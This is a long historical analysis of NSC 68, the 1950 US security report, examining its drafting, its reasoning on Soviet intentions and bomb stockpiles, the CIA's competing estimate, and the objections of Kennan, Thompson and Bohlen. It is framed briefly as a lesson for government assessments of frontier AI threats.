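# NSC 68, its missing dissent, and government assessments of frontier AI threats

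## What was NSC 68, and why was it written?

NSC 68 was a secret report on American policy toward the Soviet Union that President Harry Truman received on 7 April 1950. Its full title was "United States Objectives and Programs for National Security", and NSC stands for the National Security Council, the small body of senior officials that advises the president on foreign and military affairs. In about seventy pages, a team from the State and Defense Departments described the Soviet leadership as bent on dominating the world and called for a rapid build-up of strength, including a large military build-up, in the non-Communist countries. Truman approved the conclusions that September, three months into the Korean War. *NSC-68* (Drew and Nitze, 1994), a collection of the main documents, credits the report with setting the framework of American security policy for most of the Cold War.

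Critics of official threat assessments often cite NSC 68 as an example of what goes wrong when a government stops listening to its own experts. The same worry now applies to government assessments of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments assess the dangers of these models because they can help people carry out cyberattacks or develop weapons, and can act in ways their developers did not intend. Specialists disagree about how serious the harm could become.

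### Containment and the shocks of 1949

The United States and the Soviet Union had fought Germany as allies, and for a while after 1945 most American officials hoped to go on working with Moscow. George Kennan, a diplomat at the Moscow embassy, thought this unrealistic. In a long telegram of February 1946, and then in a magazine article of July 1947 that he signed "X", he argued that each Soviet success encouraged further expansion. If the United States resisted steadily, he thought, the strain would lead in time to "the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power". This policy, called containment, meant stopping further Soviet expansion without a war and waiting for the Soviet system to change from within. At first the United States relied largely on economic means. It took over the support of Greece and Turkey from Britain in 1947, and paid for recovery in western Europe through the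 Marshall Plan.

Kennan became the first director of the Policy Planning Staff, the State Department's strategy office, in May 1947. His staff did much of the work on NSC 20/4, the policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 and that NSC 68 later replaced. NSC 20/4 already stated that the ultimate objective of the Soviet leaders was "the domination of the world", so this claim was official policy some sixteen months before NSC 68. It also concluded that Moscow was probably not planning any deliberate armed action against the United States and was still working mainly by political means.

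In late August 1949, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Truman announced it on 23 September, and newspapers noted that it had come three years earlier than predicted. The United States and its allies had far fewer troops in Europe than the Soviet Union did, and they relied on the threat of atomic attack to deter an invasion. That threat would be much weaker once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind. In October, Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China, and the defeated Nationalists withdrew to Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* recounts the bitter argument that followed in the United States over who had "lost" China. Senator Joseph McCarthy responded in February 1950 by alleging that Communists filled the State Department. Drafting of NSC 68 began in the department that same month.

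### The directive of 31 January 1950

The question of whether to build a hydrogen bomb led directly to NSC 68. The bombs of 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb would use a fission explosion to fuse light atoms, and it could be hundreds of times more powerful. Truman asked a special committee whether to pursue one. Its members, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, were Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work. Paul Nitze, who had just succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, recalled that after heated debate the deciding question was whether the Soviets could build such a weapon. Truman's advisers told him that the Soviets could.

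Truman's order was narrower than the decision to build the bomb that histories often describe. In his letter to Lilienthal, described in *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he directed the commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work jointly.

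The committee had also recognized that a successful test would create strong pressure to produce and store the weapons. Its members thought nobody could sensibly decide when to use them without first reviewing the whole of American strategy. On their recommendation, Truman sent identical letters to Acheson and Johnson the same day, 31 January. He told them to reconsider what the country was trying to achieve, in peace as well as in war, and what those aims meant for its military planning, in view of the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability and possible thermonuclear bomb capability". The National Security Council's *NSC 68* opens with this instruction.

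Truman's wording concerns Soviet weapons and includes no question about what the Soviet leaders wanted or how much the United States should spend. A review of national objectives could hardly have avoided either subject, but the drafters took them up early and discussed them at length. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noticed this when he read the draft on 27 February. The State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the State–Defense Policy Review Group* (1950) reports his remark that the assignment seemed to call for answers to questions such as whether to stockpile the hydrogen bomb. Nitze replied that the group had discussed such questions and decided that it needed a basic framework before it could answer them. The outline attached to that day's minutes has no chapter on atomic weapons, but the finished report has one after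 the chapters on Soviet aims and on the strengths of the two sides.

### The people and their posts

Acheson and Johnson were jointly responsible for the review. Acheson favored a stronger response to Moscow, but Johnson had promised Truman to hold the military budget to about $13 billion a year. He suspected the State Department of conspiring with the armed services to exceed that limit.

Nitze's staff did the actual work. This was normal at the time. The National Security Council had few employees of its own, Truman had attended only twelve of its fifty-one meetings before the Korean War, and many "NSC" papers originated in the Policy Planning Staff. Nitze led a joint team, the State–Defense Policy Review Group, which first met on 8 February. He had a background in finance and had studied the effects of wartime bombing. The chapter *NSC-68* in the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*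 contrasts him with Kennan because Nitze took no particular interest in Russian history or in what motivated the Russian people.

The State Department's leading Soviet specialists held other posts. The National Archives' *George Kennan Says Farewell to the Policy Planning Staff, 1950* (2019) explains that Kennan had stepped down because he found his ideas out of step with those of Acheson and other senior officials. He remained the department's Counselor, a senior advisory position. (The State Department's *George Frost Kennan* ends his time as planning director in May 1949, but The Foreign Service Journal (2004) gives 31 December, which fits Nitze's start on 1 January.) Llewellyn Thompson was Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs when he sent Acheson his comments on the draft in *Memorandum by the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Thompson)*.

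Charles Bohlen was consulted on NSC 68 as a critic from outside the review group, and the later lists that make him a member are wrong. The minutes for 27 February name ten officials besides Oppenheimer, but not Bohlen, and the State Department's record of the 10 March meeting does not list him either. These two attendance lists are not enough to settle the matter, since *America's Cold Warrior* counts John Paton Davies and Louis Halle among Nitze's team, and neither man appears on them. Bohlen's postings are much stronger evidence. According to the State Department's *Charles Eustis Bohlen*, he left the Counselor's post in Washington in August 1949 and did not return to it until July 1951. In between he was minister, a senior diplomat, at the Paris embassy, as The Foreign Service Journal (2021) confirms. In October 1950 he was signing telegrams as the embassy's acting head, including *The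 Chargé in France (Bohlen) to the Secretary of State*. He did see drafts of NSC 68, and Nitze remembered in 1993 that Bohlen and Kennan had both objected to the language on Soviet objectives.

### From draft to policy

Most of the dates below come from the chronology in Drew and Nitze's volume.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 1950 | Truman orders the review |
| 8 February | The review group meets for the first time |
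| 23 February | The group circulates a draft |
| 22 March | Johnson refuses to sit through a briefing on the results |
| 7 April | The report goes to Truman with the approval of Acheson and Johnson |
| 12 April | Truman refers it to the National Security Council and asks what it would cost |
| 24 June | North Korea attacks South Korea (25 June, Korean time) |
| 30 September | Truman approves the conclusions |
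| 1975 | The government declassifies the report |

Drafting NSC 68 took about two months, and approval took nearly six more. On 12 April Truman wrote to ask for "a clearer indication of the programs which are envisaged in the Report", with estimates of their probable cost, because NSC 68 gave no figures. According to Nitze, Acheson had wanted the figures left out so that the government would settle its policy before dealing with the means. Officials were still working on the costs when North Korea invaded South Korea in June.

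Accounts differ on whom the drafters were writing for. Acheson said in his memoirs that the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out. Nitze objected to this in his 1993 lecture, saying the drafters believed that the president needed a thorough assessment for a few senior readers and that the question of informing the public could wait. But *America's Cold Warrior* reports that Nitze told a seminar in 1953 that he had meant the paper to open a political campaign for more defense money. He also said he had kept truly secret material to about one percent of the paper so that the government could release the rest.

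The earlier statement deserves more weight because he made it only three years after the event. The phrase "a gospel which lends itself to preaching" is often cited to show that the paper was propaganda, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. In the minutes of 10 March, Henry Smyth, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, used the phrase to complain that the draft lacked such a gospel. Drew's introduction instead has Nitze using it to describe what the drafters wanted. Nitze actually answered Smyth that the group had this in mind, and that it might fit better in a speech for the president than in the study itself.

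### Terms for judging a threat assessment

Capability is what an adversary or a system could do, and intention is what it aims or tends to do. NSC 20/4 assessed the two separately, judging that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months but that Moscow was probably not planning to start a war with the United States.

A worst-case assessment is based on the most dangerous plausible reading of the evidence. A general who hears that the Soviet army has 175 divisions, and prepares to meet all of them at full strength, is using one. This can be reasonable if being caught unprepared would do enough harm. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. The general would be inflating the threat if he had good reports that many of those divisions existed mostly on paper but kept telling the cabinet that all 175 were ready to fight.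 An estimate that later turns out too high may be an honest mistake, so whether it was inflated depends on what people knew when they made it.

Recorded dissent is disagreement printed in the assessment itself, where the decision-maker can see it. An example is a footnote in a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, in which the Air Force gives a higher count of Soviet missiles than the other agencies do. A critical memorandum counts only if it reaches the decision-maker along with the assessment.

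### The charge against NSC 68

In the usual telling, Nitze's group always chose the most severe reading of Soviet conduct and cited only evidence that supported it. The group left out Kennan, Thompson and Bohlen, who knew the Soviet Union better than anyone else in the government. Truman received a frightening picture with no sign that his specialists doubted it, and an enormous military build-up followed.

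Newman, in *ISSA Proceedings 1998*, sees a long and bitter fight where some other historians see a silenced opposition. In his account, Acheson and Nitze thought of Stalin much as an earlier generation should have thought of Hitler, as a ruler set on destroying his rivals, while Kennan and Bohlen believed that Moscow hoped to avoid a war and would expand only where it met little resistance. Newman thinks neither side won outright, and that the last paper in the NSC 68 series, delivered in January 1953, was a muddle of both positions.

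Whether the three specialists were "left out" depends on what the phrase means. None of them appears in the two attendance lists, but all three commented on drafts, so the group clearly did not keep the paper from them. That doesn't settle whether their comments changed anything, or whether Truman could have learned of their doubts from the text he was given. The charge about evidence is also separate from the charge about people, because a group can consult every expert and still write a one-sided paper. The State Department has since published many of the minutes and memoranda from those months, and this report tests each part of the charge against them.

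## How does NSC 68 make its case?

Drew and Nitze reprint the text of NSC 68, so any reader can check the charge about evidence against it. NSC 68 has nine chapters and a set of conclusions. It begins with what the Soviet leaders wanted and why they could not live alongside free societies. The middle chapters compare the strength of the two sides and work out when a heavy Soviet atomic attack might become possible. In the ninth chapter, the drafters consider what the United States should do and reject every course but one.

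### The Kremlin's design

The third chapter is only a few paragraphs long, but the rest of the paper depends on it. It describes the "fundamental design" of the people who controlled the Soviet Union and the international Communist movement. NSC 68 says these people wanted above all to keep their absolute power, "first in the Soviet Union" and second in the areas they already held. In the minds of the Soviet leaders, it says, this design required "the dynamic extension of their authority" and eventually the removal of all effective opposition. A few lines later, the chapter says that the design calls for the destruction of non-Communist governments, that the Soviet Union is trying to dominate Europe and Asia, and that the United States is its principal enemy.

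This passage treats expansion as a means of holding on to power, so the argument depends largely on why the Soviet leaders would need to expand to keep it. The fourth chapter argues that a free society threatens a dictatorship simply by existing, because the idea of freedom is "peculiarly and intolerably subversive of the idea of slavery". On this view, the Kremlin could not tolerate even a mild and harmless free country, and no concession would make it feel safe.

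The contrast between freedom and slavery also changed what counted as a loss. NSC 68 said that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Its example was Czechoslovakia, where Communists had taken full control in February 1948. It conceded that the country's resources were already at Soviet disposal, but held that the worse loss was in the "intangible scale of values". This reasoning makes it hard to argue that one country matters less than another. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze had earlier tried and failed to extend American attention beyond the five centers of power that Kennan thought decisive, to the world as a whole.

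When Oppenheimer read the draft in February, he asked whether the group was so sure that the comparison was between "jet black and pure white". According to the State Department's minutes, Nitze answered that he did not think the draft gave that impression. The finished paper still calls the Soviet Union a "slave state" and describes the concentration camp as the model for the society its rulers wanted.

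NSC 68 seldom qualified its claims about Soviet motives. It called the Kremlin "inescapably militant" because the regime led a world revolutionary movement, had inherited Russian imperialism and was a totalitarian dictatorship. Other officials were arguing about these points, but NSC 68 did not mention the disagreement. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, drafted that winter, described Russian expansion as mostly cautious and opportunistic. The State Department's own intelligence office replied that Russian rulers had mixed caution with recklessness.

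The evidence for these claims about motive is also thin. NSC 68 quotes a law book by Andrei Vyshinsky, a statement by Stalin that Leninist tactics were binding on every Communist party, and a phrase from a party congress. Yet it also says that Soviet statements of doctrine "offer no reliable guide to future actions", which lets a writer cite aggressive doctrine and ignore doctrine that calls for patience. NSC 68 discounts peaceful conduct too, treating the Soviet "peace policy" as a device for dividing the West and repeating a warning from NSC 20/4 about a "deceptive change in Soviet tactics". Little could have counted against the theory except a change as large as the Soviet Union opening itself to inspection or leaving eastern Europe.

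### From what Moscow could do to what it would do

The chapters on economic and military strength are more careful. The American economy produced about $250 billion in 1949 and the Soviet economy about $65 billion. The United States made 80 million tons of steel and the Soviet Union 21.5 million. The drafters worried about how the two countries used their resources. The Soviet Union spent 13.8 percent of its output on its armed forces, compared with 6 to 7 percent for the United States, and put about twice as much steel to military use despite producing much less.

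NSC 68 relies on the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, for its estimate of what Soviet forces could do in a major war in 1950. The Chiefs believed that these forces could immediately overrun most of western Europe, drive toward the oil of the Middle East, bomb Britain and attack selected North American targets with atomic weapons. The paper acknowledges several unknowns here, including whether the Soviet Union had the reserves for a long war.

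NSC 68 is less careful about the purpose of Soviet forces. It says the Soviet Union had forces "far in excess of those necessary to defend its national territory" and treats this as evidence of a design for world domination. But Germany had invaded the Soviet Union nine years before, and Soviet leaders might have thought they needed more divisions for defense than NSC 68 assumed. CIA analysts considered the same army and the same annexations, and concluded that neither was a sure sign of plans for worldwide military aggression.

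NSC 68 moved most clearly from Soviet capability to Soviet intention in its fifth chapter. It granted that Moscow looked for the greatest results at the smallest risk, and found "traditional Russian caution" in this. But if the Kremlin became convinced that it could bring down the United States with one blow, the paper argued, nothing in Soviet theory or practice justified a prediction that "it would not seek that solution". Without evidence that the Kremlin would attack, NSC 68 asked doubters to prove that it wouldn't, which nobody could have done with so little known about decisions inside the Kremlin. This is defensible as a worst-case assessment, especially from officials who remembered Pearl Harbor. But the paper never estimated how likely an attack would be once it became possible.

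### Why 1954?

The drafters started from a forecast of the Soviet bomb stockpile. They credited it to CIA estimates and reported that the State Department, the three armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed with it. The figures are almost the same as those in the CIA's estimate of that spring:

| Middle of | Soviet bombs in NSC 68 | Soviet bombs in the CIA's estimate |
|---|---|---|
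| 1950 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25–45 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 45–90 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 70–135 |
| 1954 | 200 | 120–200 |

NSC 68 then estimated how many Soviet bombs would hit their targets. The government had "no evaluated estimate" of Soviet accuracy, so the paper suggested 40 to 60 percent as a planning figure. At that rate, 80 to 120 of 200 bombs would hit, or about 100. NSC 68 called the day the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs "a critical date" because 100 bombs on American targets "would seriously damage this country".

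Only the last row of the table differs, and the argument depends on it. The CIA analysts wrote that no estimate beyond 1953 could be well founded. They suggested 120 to 200 bombs for mid-1954, supposing that Soviet plants might grow by half after 1952, and elsewhere put the 200th bomb anywhere from mid-1954 to the end of 1955. NSC 68 uses the highest number and the earliest date, 200 bombs in mid-1954. With the low figure of 120, the same arithmetic gives only 48 to 72 hits. The drafters may have copied the 200 from another document, so the table does not prove that they removed the lower figure. NSC 68 also warned that the forecast could be too low if Moscow had hidden plants, or too high if its known plants ran into trouble, but it gave Truman no range for the year that mattered most. In February, Oppenheimer had wondered whether the Soviets were planting information to look stronger. Two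 of the Defense Department's men told him they did not think the estimates were too gloomy.

A hundred hits would not by themselves make a war likely, so NSC 68 needed several more assumptions. One was that the Soviet Union already had enough bombers. These were copies of the American B-29, and the CIA analysts expected that some crews might have to fly one way. NSC 68 stated openly that the attack also had to come as a surprise and meet no stronger defenses than the United States had already planned. The most demanding assumption was that Soviet leaders would believe their first strike would leave the United States unable to retaliate with its own atomic bombs. In that case, NSC 68 said, the Kremlin "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". Two large atomic forces would then be "an incitement to war", because the side that struck first would gain so much.

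The numbers do not support the idea that the Soviet Union could have made a decisive attack in 1954. In the CIA's estimate, the armed services forecast that 50 to 125 bombs on target could keep the United States from immediately launching its own atomic attack. A possibly decisive attack, with more than ten million casualties, would take up to 200 on target. If only 40 to 60 percent of bombs arrived, the Soviet Union would need a stockpile of roughly 330 to 500 to land 200.

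NSC 68 predicted serious damage within four years and added that at some later time "the possibility of a decisive initial attack cannot be excluded". But it described the goal of its recommended program as averting a "disastrous situation" that might arise in 1954, so a hurried reader could easily think it dated the possible decisive attack to that year.

The date also made the decision urgent. The drafters estimated that a significant increase in military strength took two to three years in peacetime. On that estimate, the United States had to begin between mid-1951 and mid-1952 at the latest to be ready by mid-1954.

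### Four courses of action

The ninth chapter of the text that Drew and Nitze reprint sets out four possible policies. The United States could continue its present programs, withdraw into isolation, go to war soon, or build up the strength of the non-Communist world more rapidly.

NSC 68 argued that continuing current policy would lead to isolation. Soviet strength would grow faster, the allies would lose heart, and Americans would withdraw step by step until they had given up positions of vital interest. Isolation would hand most of Europe and Asia to Moscow and leave the United States "to capitulate or to fight alone". NSC 68 rejected war on practical grounds, because atomic bombing would probably neither force a surrender nor keep Soviet troops out of western Europe, and on moral grounds, because a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". The heading for the last option begins "The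 Remaining Course of Action".

NSC 68 treats the option of war more fairly than the word "rigged" suggests. Some Americans did favor attacking the Soviet Union before it had more bombs, and NSC 68 calls one of their arguments powerful before rejecting the idea. It makes one exception, for when a Soviet attack is already on its way or imminent.

The main weakness of NSC 68's list is that it offers nothing between the first policy, continuing the current course, and the fourth, a rapid build-up. The government could, for example, have raised military spending moderately, or concentrated on air defense and protecting its bombers. NSC 68 dismisses all such options with the remark that "half-measures will be more costly and more dangerous". It also rules out diplomacy as an alternative, describing negotiation as "not a possible separate course of action" but a way to win support for the build-up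 and later to record its results.

NSC 68 proposed a program with eleven parts. It called for much more military spending, more military aid to allies, some additional economic aid, civil defense, better intelligence, and covert operations to encourage revolt in selected countries under Soviet control. Higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending would help pay for it. NSC 68 gave no total cost but argued that the country could afford the program. In an emergency, the United States could devote more than half of its output to military purposes, investment and foreign aid, as it had in the Second World War, when personal consumption still rose by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944. With the build-up in place, the critical date would be "pushed into the future", and the Soviet system would have time to change.

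### Did the drafters cite only the most severe claims?

They did not. Besides the order of aims in the third chapter, the text contains many milder passages:

- The drafters ruled out "unconditional surrender" as a war aim, along with the subjugation of the Russian people and the destruction of Russia's economic potential. An immediate objective of American policy was coexistence "on tolerable terms".
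- They wrote that the Kremlin did not feel secure at home, that its satellites might break away as Yugoslavia had, and that Stalin's death could bring instability. Moscow probably did not yet think its forces strong enough to start a war involving the United States.
- They criticized the existing "diplomatic freeze" and advised leaving Moscow room to retreat without losing face.
- They thought American atomic weapons "probably adequate" for the moment to deter a deliberate attack. In the long run, they added, the United States would gain if all countries effectively gave such weapons up.
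- In the conclusions, which Drew and Nitze also reprint, they repeated the finding of NSC 20/4 that Soviet leaders "probably do not intend deliberate armed action" against the United States at that time. They also repeated its warnings that an American miscalculation could cause a war and that "excessive armament" could weaken the country.

The passage from NSC 20/4 is the most important of these because it directly concerns the likelihood of war and is in the part of the paper that Truman was asked to approve. The popular version of the story is therefore wrong on this point.

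These passages mostly did not influence the recommendations. NSC 68 listed the Kremlin's weaknesses but called them "largely inoperative" as long as Moscow kept the initiative. It said the United States should always be ready to negotiate, but that for some time after the build-up began, an offer of a general settlement "could be only a tactic". It introduced the passage from NSC 20/4 with the words "Allowing for the immediacy of the danger", and the judgment in that passage dated from 1948, before Moscow had the bomb. Thompson told Acheson that the conclusions did not follow logically from the analysis, and suggested moving the quotations from NSC 20/4 to the beginning.

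Nitze's view of the danger had been somewhat different when the work began. On 8 February, the day the review group first met, he circulated a study called "Recent Soviet Moves". According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought growing confidence was leading the Soviet leaders to take bigger risks, perhaps including local uses of force, and that a general war might follow by accident. He did not think Moscow was plotting a surprise attack. The finished paper keeps the danger of accident in its conclusions, but the timetable in its chapter on atomic weapons depends on a planned surprise attack.

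### The CIA's estimate

The CIA's analytical branch, the Office of Reports and Estimates, began work in October 1949 on what the Soviet bomb meant for the likelihood of war. The result is usually known by its serial number, ORE 91-49, and bears the date 6 April 1950, one day before Truman received NSC 68. (The CIA's online catalogue gives 4 March instead.)

NSC 68 and the CIA paper agree on the ultimate Soviet aim. The CIA analysts wrote that Moscow wanted a Communist world under its own domination and would use any weapon or tactic that promised success. They disagreed with Nitze's group about the means. They saw "no firm basis for an assumption" that the Soviet Union then intended to use military force deliberately if this involved war with a potentially stronger United States. In their view, Soviet leaders believed that capitalism would collapse by itself, so they preferred to hasten the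 collapse through subversion and revolution. An open invasion would unite the world against Moscow and discredit its claim to lead a revolution. The analysts therefore saw a stable international order and a sound society at home as the first line of American defense.

The analysts thought the Soviet leaders would launch a deliberate atomic attack only if they were almost certain of achieving surprise and preventing effective retaliation. They would probably also need a better bomber. The regime was itself unusually vulnerable to atomic bombs, because a few strikes on Moscow could destroy the center from which it controlled everything.

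But the estimate also listed several ways a war could start by miscalculation, and its analysts expected Moscow to take greater risks as its strength grew. They granted that Moscow would be more likely to attack deliberately if it could knock the United States out quickly. They also admitted that no one had yet made a realistic estimate of what Soviet bombers could deliver.

Analysts at the agency had long shared their general view. In *Assessing the Soviet Threat*, a CIA collection of these early reports, Kuhns finds that from 1946 onward analysts consistently judged Soviet moves unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. They held to that judgment during the Berlin blockade and after the Soviet atomic test.

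The intelligence chief of the Atomic Energy Commission concurred in ORE 91-49. The other four agencies dissented, and the CIA printed their objections at the back.

Three of them thought the CIA underestimated the danger. The State Department's intelligence office had no evidence that Moscow was planning an attack, but it refused to treat this as evidence that Moscow did not intend one. It also thought the estimate contradicted itself by saying that Soviet leaders would use any weapon that promised success and that their ideology committed them to revolution instead of war. The office argued that their choice would depend on whether an attack looked advantageous, and that the bomb might have changed that.

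The Army's intelligence chief wanted the CIA to withdraw the paper because he thought it understated the threat so badly that planners who used it might endanger the country. His Air Force counterpart called it "dangerous as an intelligence basis for national policy" and declared that "we are at war right now". In the sharpest objection to the paper's reasoning, he argued that Moscow would obviously avoid a war with a stronger United States, since no aggressor starts a war he is sure of losing, and that the CIA should have asked whether atomic weapons now gave the Soviet Union a way to win.

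Naval intelligence dissented on other grounds, none of which supported greater alarm. It broadly accepted the detailed analysis but thought the summary did not follow from it. It also dismissed the idea that a major war might begin through miscalculation, and saw no sign that the Soviet leaders were losing faith in Marxism.

NSC 68 takes the State Department's side in this dispute. It says "Doctrine is not a limiting factor", which the CIA analysts denied. It cites the CIA on the number of Soviet bombs, where it could report that every agency agreed, but does not mention that the agencies disagreed about whether Moscow would use them.

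### Could the drafters have seen it?

Judging by the dates, the CIA's draft estimate could have influenced NSC 68. The CIA sent the draft to the other intelligence agencies on 10 February, the day of the review group's second meeting. From then on, the intelligence offices of the State Department and the armed services had it, while officials from the State and Defense Departments were writing NSC 68. If 6 April is the right date for the finished estimate, it came too late to influence the text, but the draft was available for eight weeks.

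There is no proof that Nitze's group read ORE 91-49. The minutes of 27 February do not mention it. The two papers have matching bomb figures, probably because both drew on an earlier joint forecast. NSC 68 attributes its figures to estimates in which all the agencies had concurred, and not all of them concurred in ORE 91-49 as a whole. The CIA's opinion may also have had little influence. In January 1949, according to Kuhns, three outside reviewers had told the National Security Council that the agency had become merely one more competitor to the older intelligence services. In 1948 only 12 of the 38 analysts in its Soviet and East European branch spoke Russian.

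Describing the dispute would not necessarily have made NSC 68 less alarming. Truman would have learned that the CIA doubted there would be a deliberate attack, but also that the intelligence chiefs of the Army, the Air Force and the State Department thought the CIA was underrating the danger. He may have been able to read this anyway, since the Office of the President was first on the distribution list for ORE 91-49.

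## What did Kennan, Thompson and Bohlen argue, and was it left out?

NSC 68 does not include its critics' objections, so the views of Kennan, Thompson and Bohlen survive only in separate papers. The CIA, by contrast, printed its critics' objections at the back of its estimate of what the Soviet bomb meant. Kennan wrote before the review group circulated a draft, and Thompson commented on a nearly finished text. Bohlen objected in 1950 but gave the fullest account of his views after October 1951, more than a year after Truman approved the conclusions.

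### Kennan's memorandum of 17 February 1950

Kennan wrote eight pages addressed to Acheson on 17 February, shortly before he left for a tour of Latin America. In them he gave his own answer to the question Truman had put to Acheson and Johnson. He was not criticizing the text of NSC 68, since the review group did not circulate its draft until the 23rd.

Newman's *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998), the conference paper that describes a bitter fight over NSC 68, quotes Kennan's memorandum at length. Kennan saw "little justification" for the impression that the cold war had "suddenly taken some drastic turn to our disadvantage". The Communist victory in China, he wrote, had ended a process that the government's own advisers had correctly analyzed long before. They had also expected Moscow to have trouble controlling a victorious Chinese movement as it controlled some of its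 eastern European satellites. Kennan thought Mao's long stay in Moscow showed they were right. He also thought direct American intervention would probably ease Moscow's difficulties.

He was just as calm about the bomb. He wrote that the Soviet atomic capability "adds no new fundamental element to the picture". *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change* (Fordham 1997) quotes a further passage in which he said that its arrival a year or two early was "of no fundamental significance". He thought Americans had so far made up the fear that Moscow would threaten other countries with a hydrogen bomb until they signed whatever it wanted.

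The finished paper contradicts Kennan on this point. In the text that Drew and Nitze reprint, the Kremlin's possession of atomic weapons "puts new power behind its design", and the risks are "of a new order of magnitude". But Kennan's lines do not fully answer the argument NSC 68 went on to make. He was writing about atomic blackmail and the situation in early 1950, while NSC 68's timetable depended on a surprise attack in 1954, with a stockpile that had grown to two hundred bombs. Someone could agree with him that the first Soviet test had changed little and still worry about an attack on that scale.

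Other parts of the government had reacted to the test much as Kennan did. Fordham notes that Truman approved a smaller military budget on 30 September 1949, one week after he announced the Soviet explosion. In October, the State Department reported in its secret weekly review that it had found no evidence that the new weapon would change Soviet foreign policy. Fordham argues from this that the events of 1949 caused no great alarm, and that Nitze and his allies had wanted higher military spending before they happened. If he is right, Kennan's memorandum was close to what the department had told the review's readers four months earlier.

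Kennan thought the contest was mainly political. Moscow predicted that non-Communist societies would fail and used the prediction as a weapon. The United States could refute it only by showing that such societies worked. "That Moscow might be refuted," he wrote, "it was necessary that something else should succeed." This meant doing many things the United States would have had to do anyway. According to Newman's summary, Kennan still expected that American arms would sometimes be needed to stop an advance.

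The drafters accepted much of this. They made it an objective to build "a successfully functioning political and economic system in the free world", and *America's Cold Warrior* judges that their aims for changing the Soviet system were in line with Kennan's NSC 20/4. They added the claim that time was short and that a large military build-up had to accompany the political work.

Newman reports that the memorandum never reached Acheson. He is a partisan writer who calls Kennan and Bohlen "voices of reason" and their opponents "fanatics", so his long quotations are more useful than his judgments. But his remark about the memorandum is a factual claim, and he bases little of his argument on it. Acheson missed a careful written argument, but he already knew roughly what Kennan thought. Nitze told McKinzie (1975), in *Paul H. Nitze Oral History Interviews, August 5 and August 6, 1975*, that he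 and Acheson had disagreed with Kennan over how to react to the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China.

### Thompson's memorandum on the draft

On 30 March 1950, Under Secretary of State James Webb sent department officials a draft report to the president and a longer staff study by the State and Defense team, and asked for comments. The finished report went to Truman eight days later. Outside consultants had already been reading the working drafts. Two of them had read all nine chapters before they met the review group on 10 March, according to the State Department's record of the meeting.

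Thompson replied to Acheson in about a page. He began by saying that the documents contained many useful analyses, "with most of which we are in agreement". He did not object to the account of what the Soviet leaders wanted, although his reply was the obvious place to do so and he was the only one of the three Soviet specialists who worked in the department's European bureau.

Thompson argued that the conclusions did not follow from the analysis. The most important conclusions called for sharp increases in military spending and military aid, and for more economic aid. Yet neither document described what the United States was already doing in these fields or planned to do. Thompson wanted "a realistic survey of present programs" and of how far the planned ones fell short. The objection is strong because it holds even if everything in the paper about the Kremlin is true. A reader who accepts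 that the danger is growing still cannot tell how much more to spend without knowing what current spending buys.

He also thought that such conclusions would need the support of Congress and the public, so he proposed that a top-level board examine them first. It might include Acheson and Johnson, General Omar Bradley, and the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. He suggested adding two men from outside the national security departments, Vannevar Bush, who had directed government science during the war, and Paul Hoffman, who ran the Marshall Plan. He also wanted the chairmen of the two Armed Services Committees in Congress. Such a board would have brought in people who had no part in writing the paper, including two who would have to defend the cost to other members of Congress.

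Thompson suspected that the board would see no need for a "very great increase" in spending. He expected it to recommend a better allocation of resources and a unified national policy. In support, he quoted the draft, which described the task as creating political and economic conditions in the free world, backed by enough force to prevent an attack, so that the Kremlin would adapt to them and gradually withdraw.

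Thompson only suspected this and offered no figures. But his view was much further from Nitze's than his polite wording suggests. Nitze told McKinzie that he had privately estimated the whole program, military and economic, would cost around $40 billion, when the military budget was about $13 billion. The paper contained no total for Thompson to dispute.

Hare, the acting assistant secretary responsible for the Near East, South Asia and Africa, also answered Webb, and he discussed Soviet behavior in more depth than Thompson did. In *Memorandum by the Acting Assistant Secretary of State*, he found the facts "alarmingly convincing" but asked whether China would strengthen the Soviet Union as much as people feared, and whether Soviet expansion might reach a point where it became more of a burden than a gain. Even if Soviet forces were as strong as predicted by mid-1954 and the United States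 had not built up adequately, Hare thought Moscow would still consider the morale of the United States and its friends, and might base its decision on whether they seemed united or dispirited.

Hare ended by saying he was in "basic agreement" with both papers, and he supported the rapid build-up. His reply shows that the department consulted widely. It also shows that an official could endorse the paper as a whole while doubting some of its main assumptions, so anyone who only counted approvals would have missed those doubts.

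### Bohlen's objection in 1950

Of the three, only Bohlen objected mainly to what the draft said about Soviet aims. In 1993 Nitze recalled that Bohlen and Kennan had objected to the language on that subject. Newman also lists Bohlen among the important officials who criticized the paper while the group was drafting and revising it.

Bohlen made the objection clearer in a letter to Nitze on 28 July 1951, soon after returning to Washington. As quoted by Newman, he complained that the latest paper in the NSC 68 series still treated the Soviet Union as "a mechanical chess player" carrying out a design prepared in advance. He called the phrase "world domination" a "misleading truth" because it tended to make readers think of Hitler.

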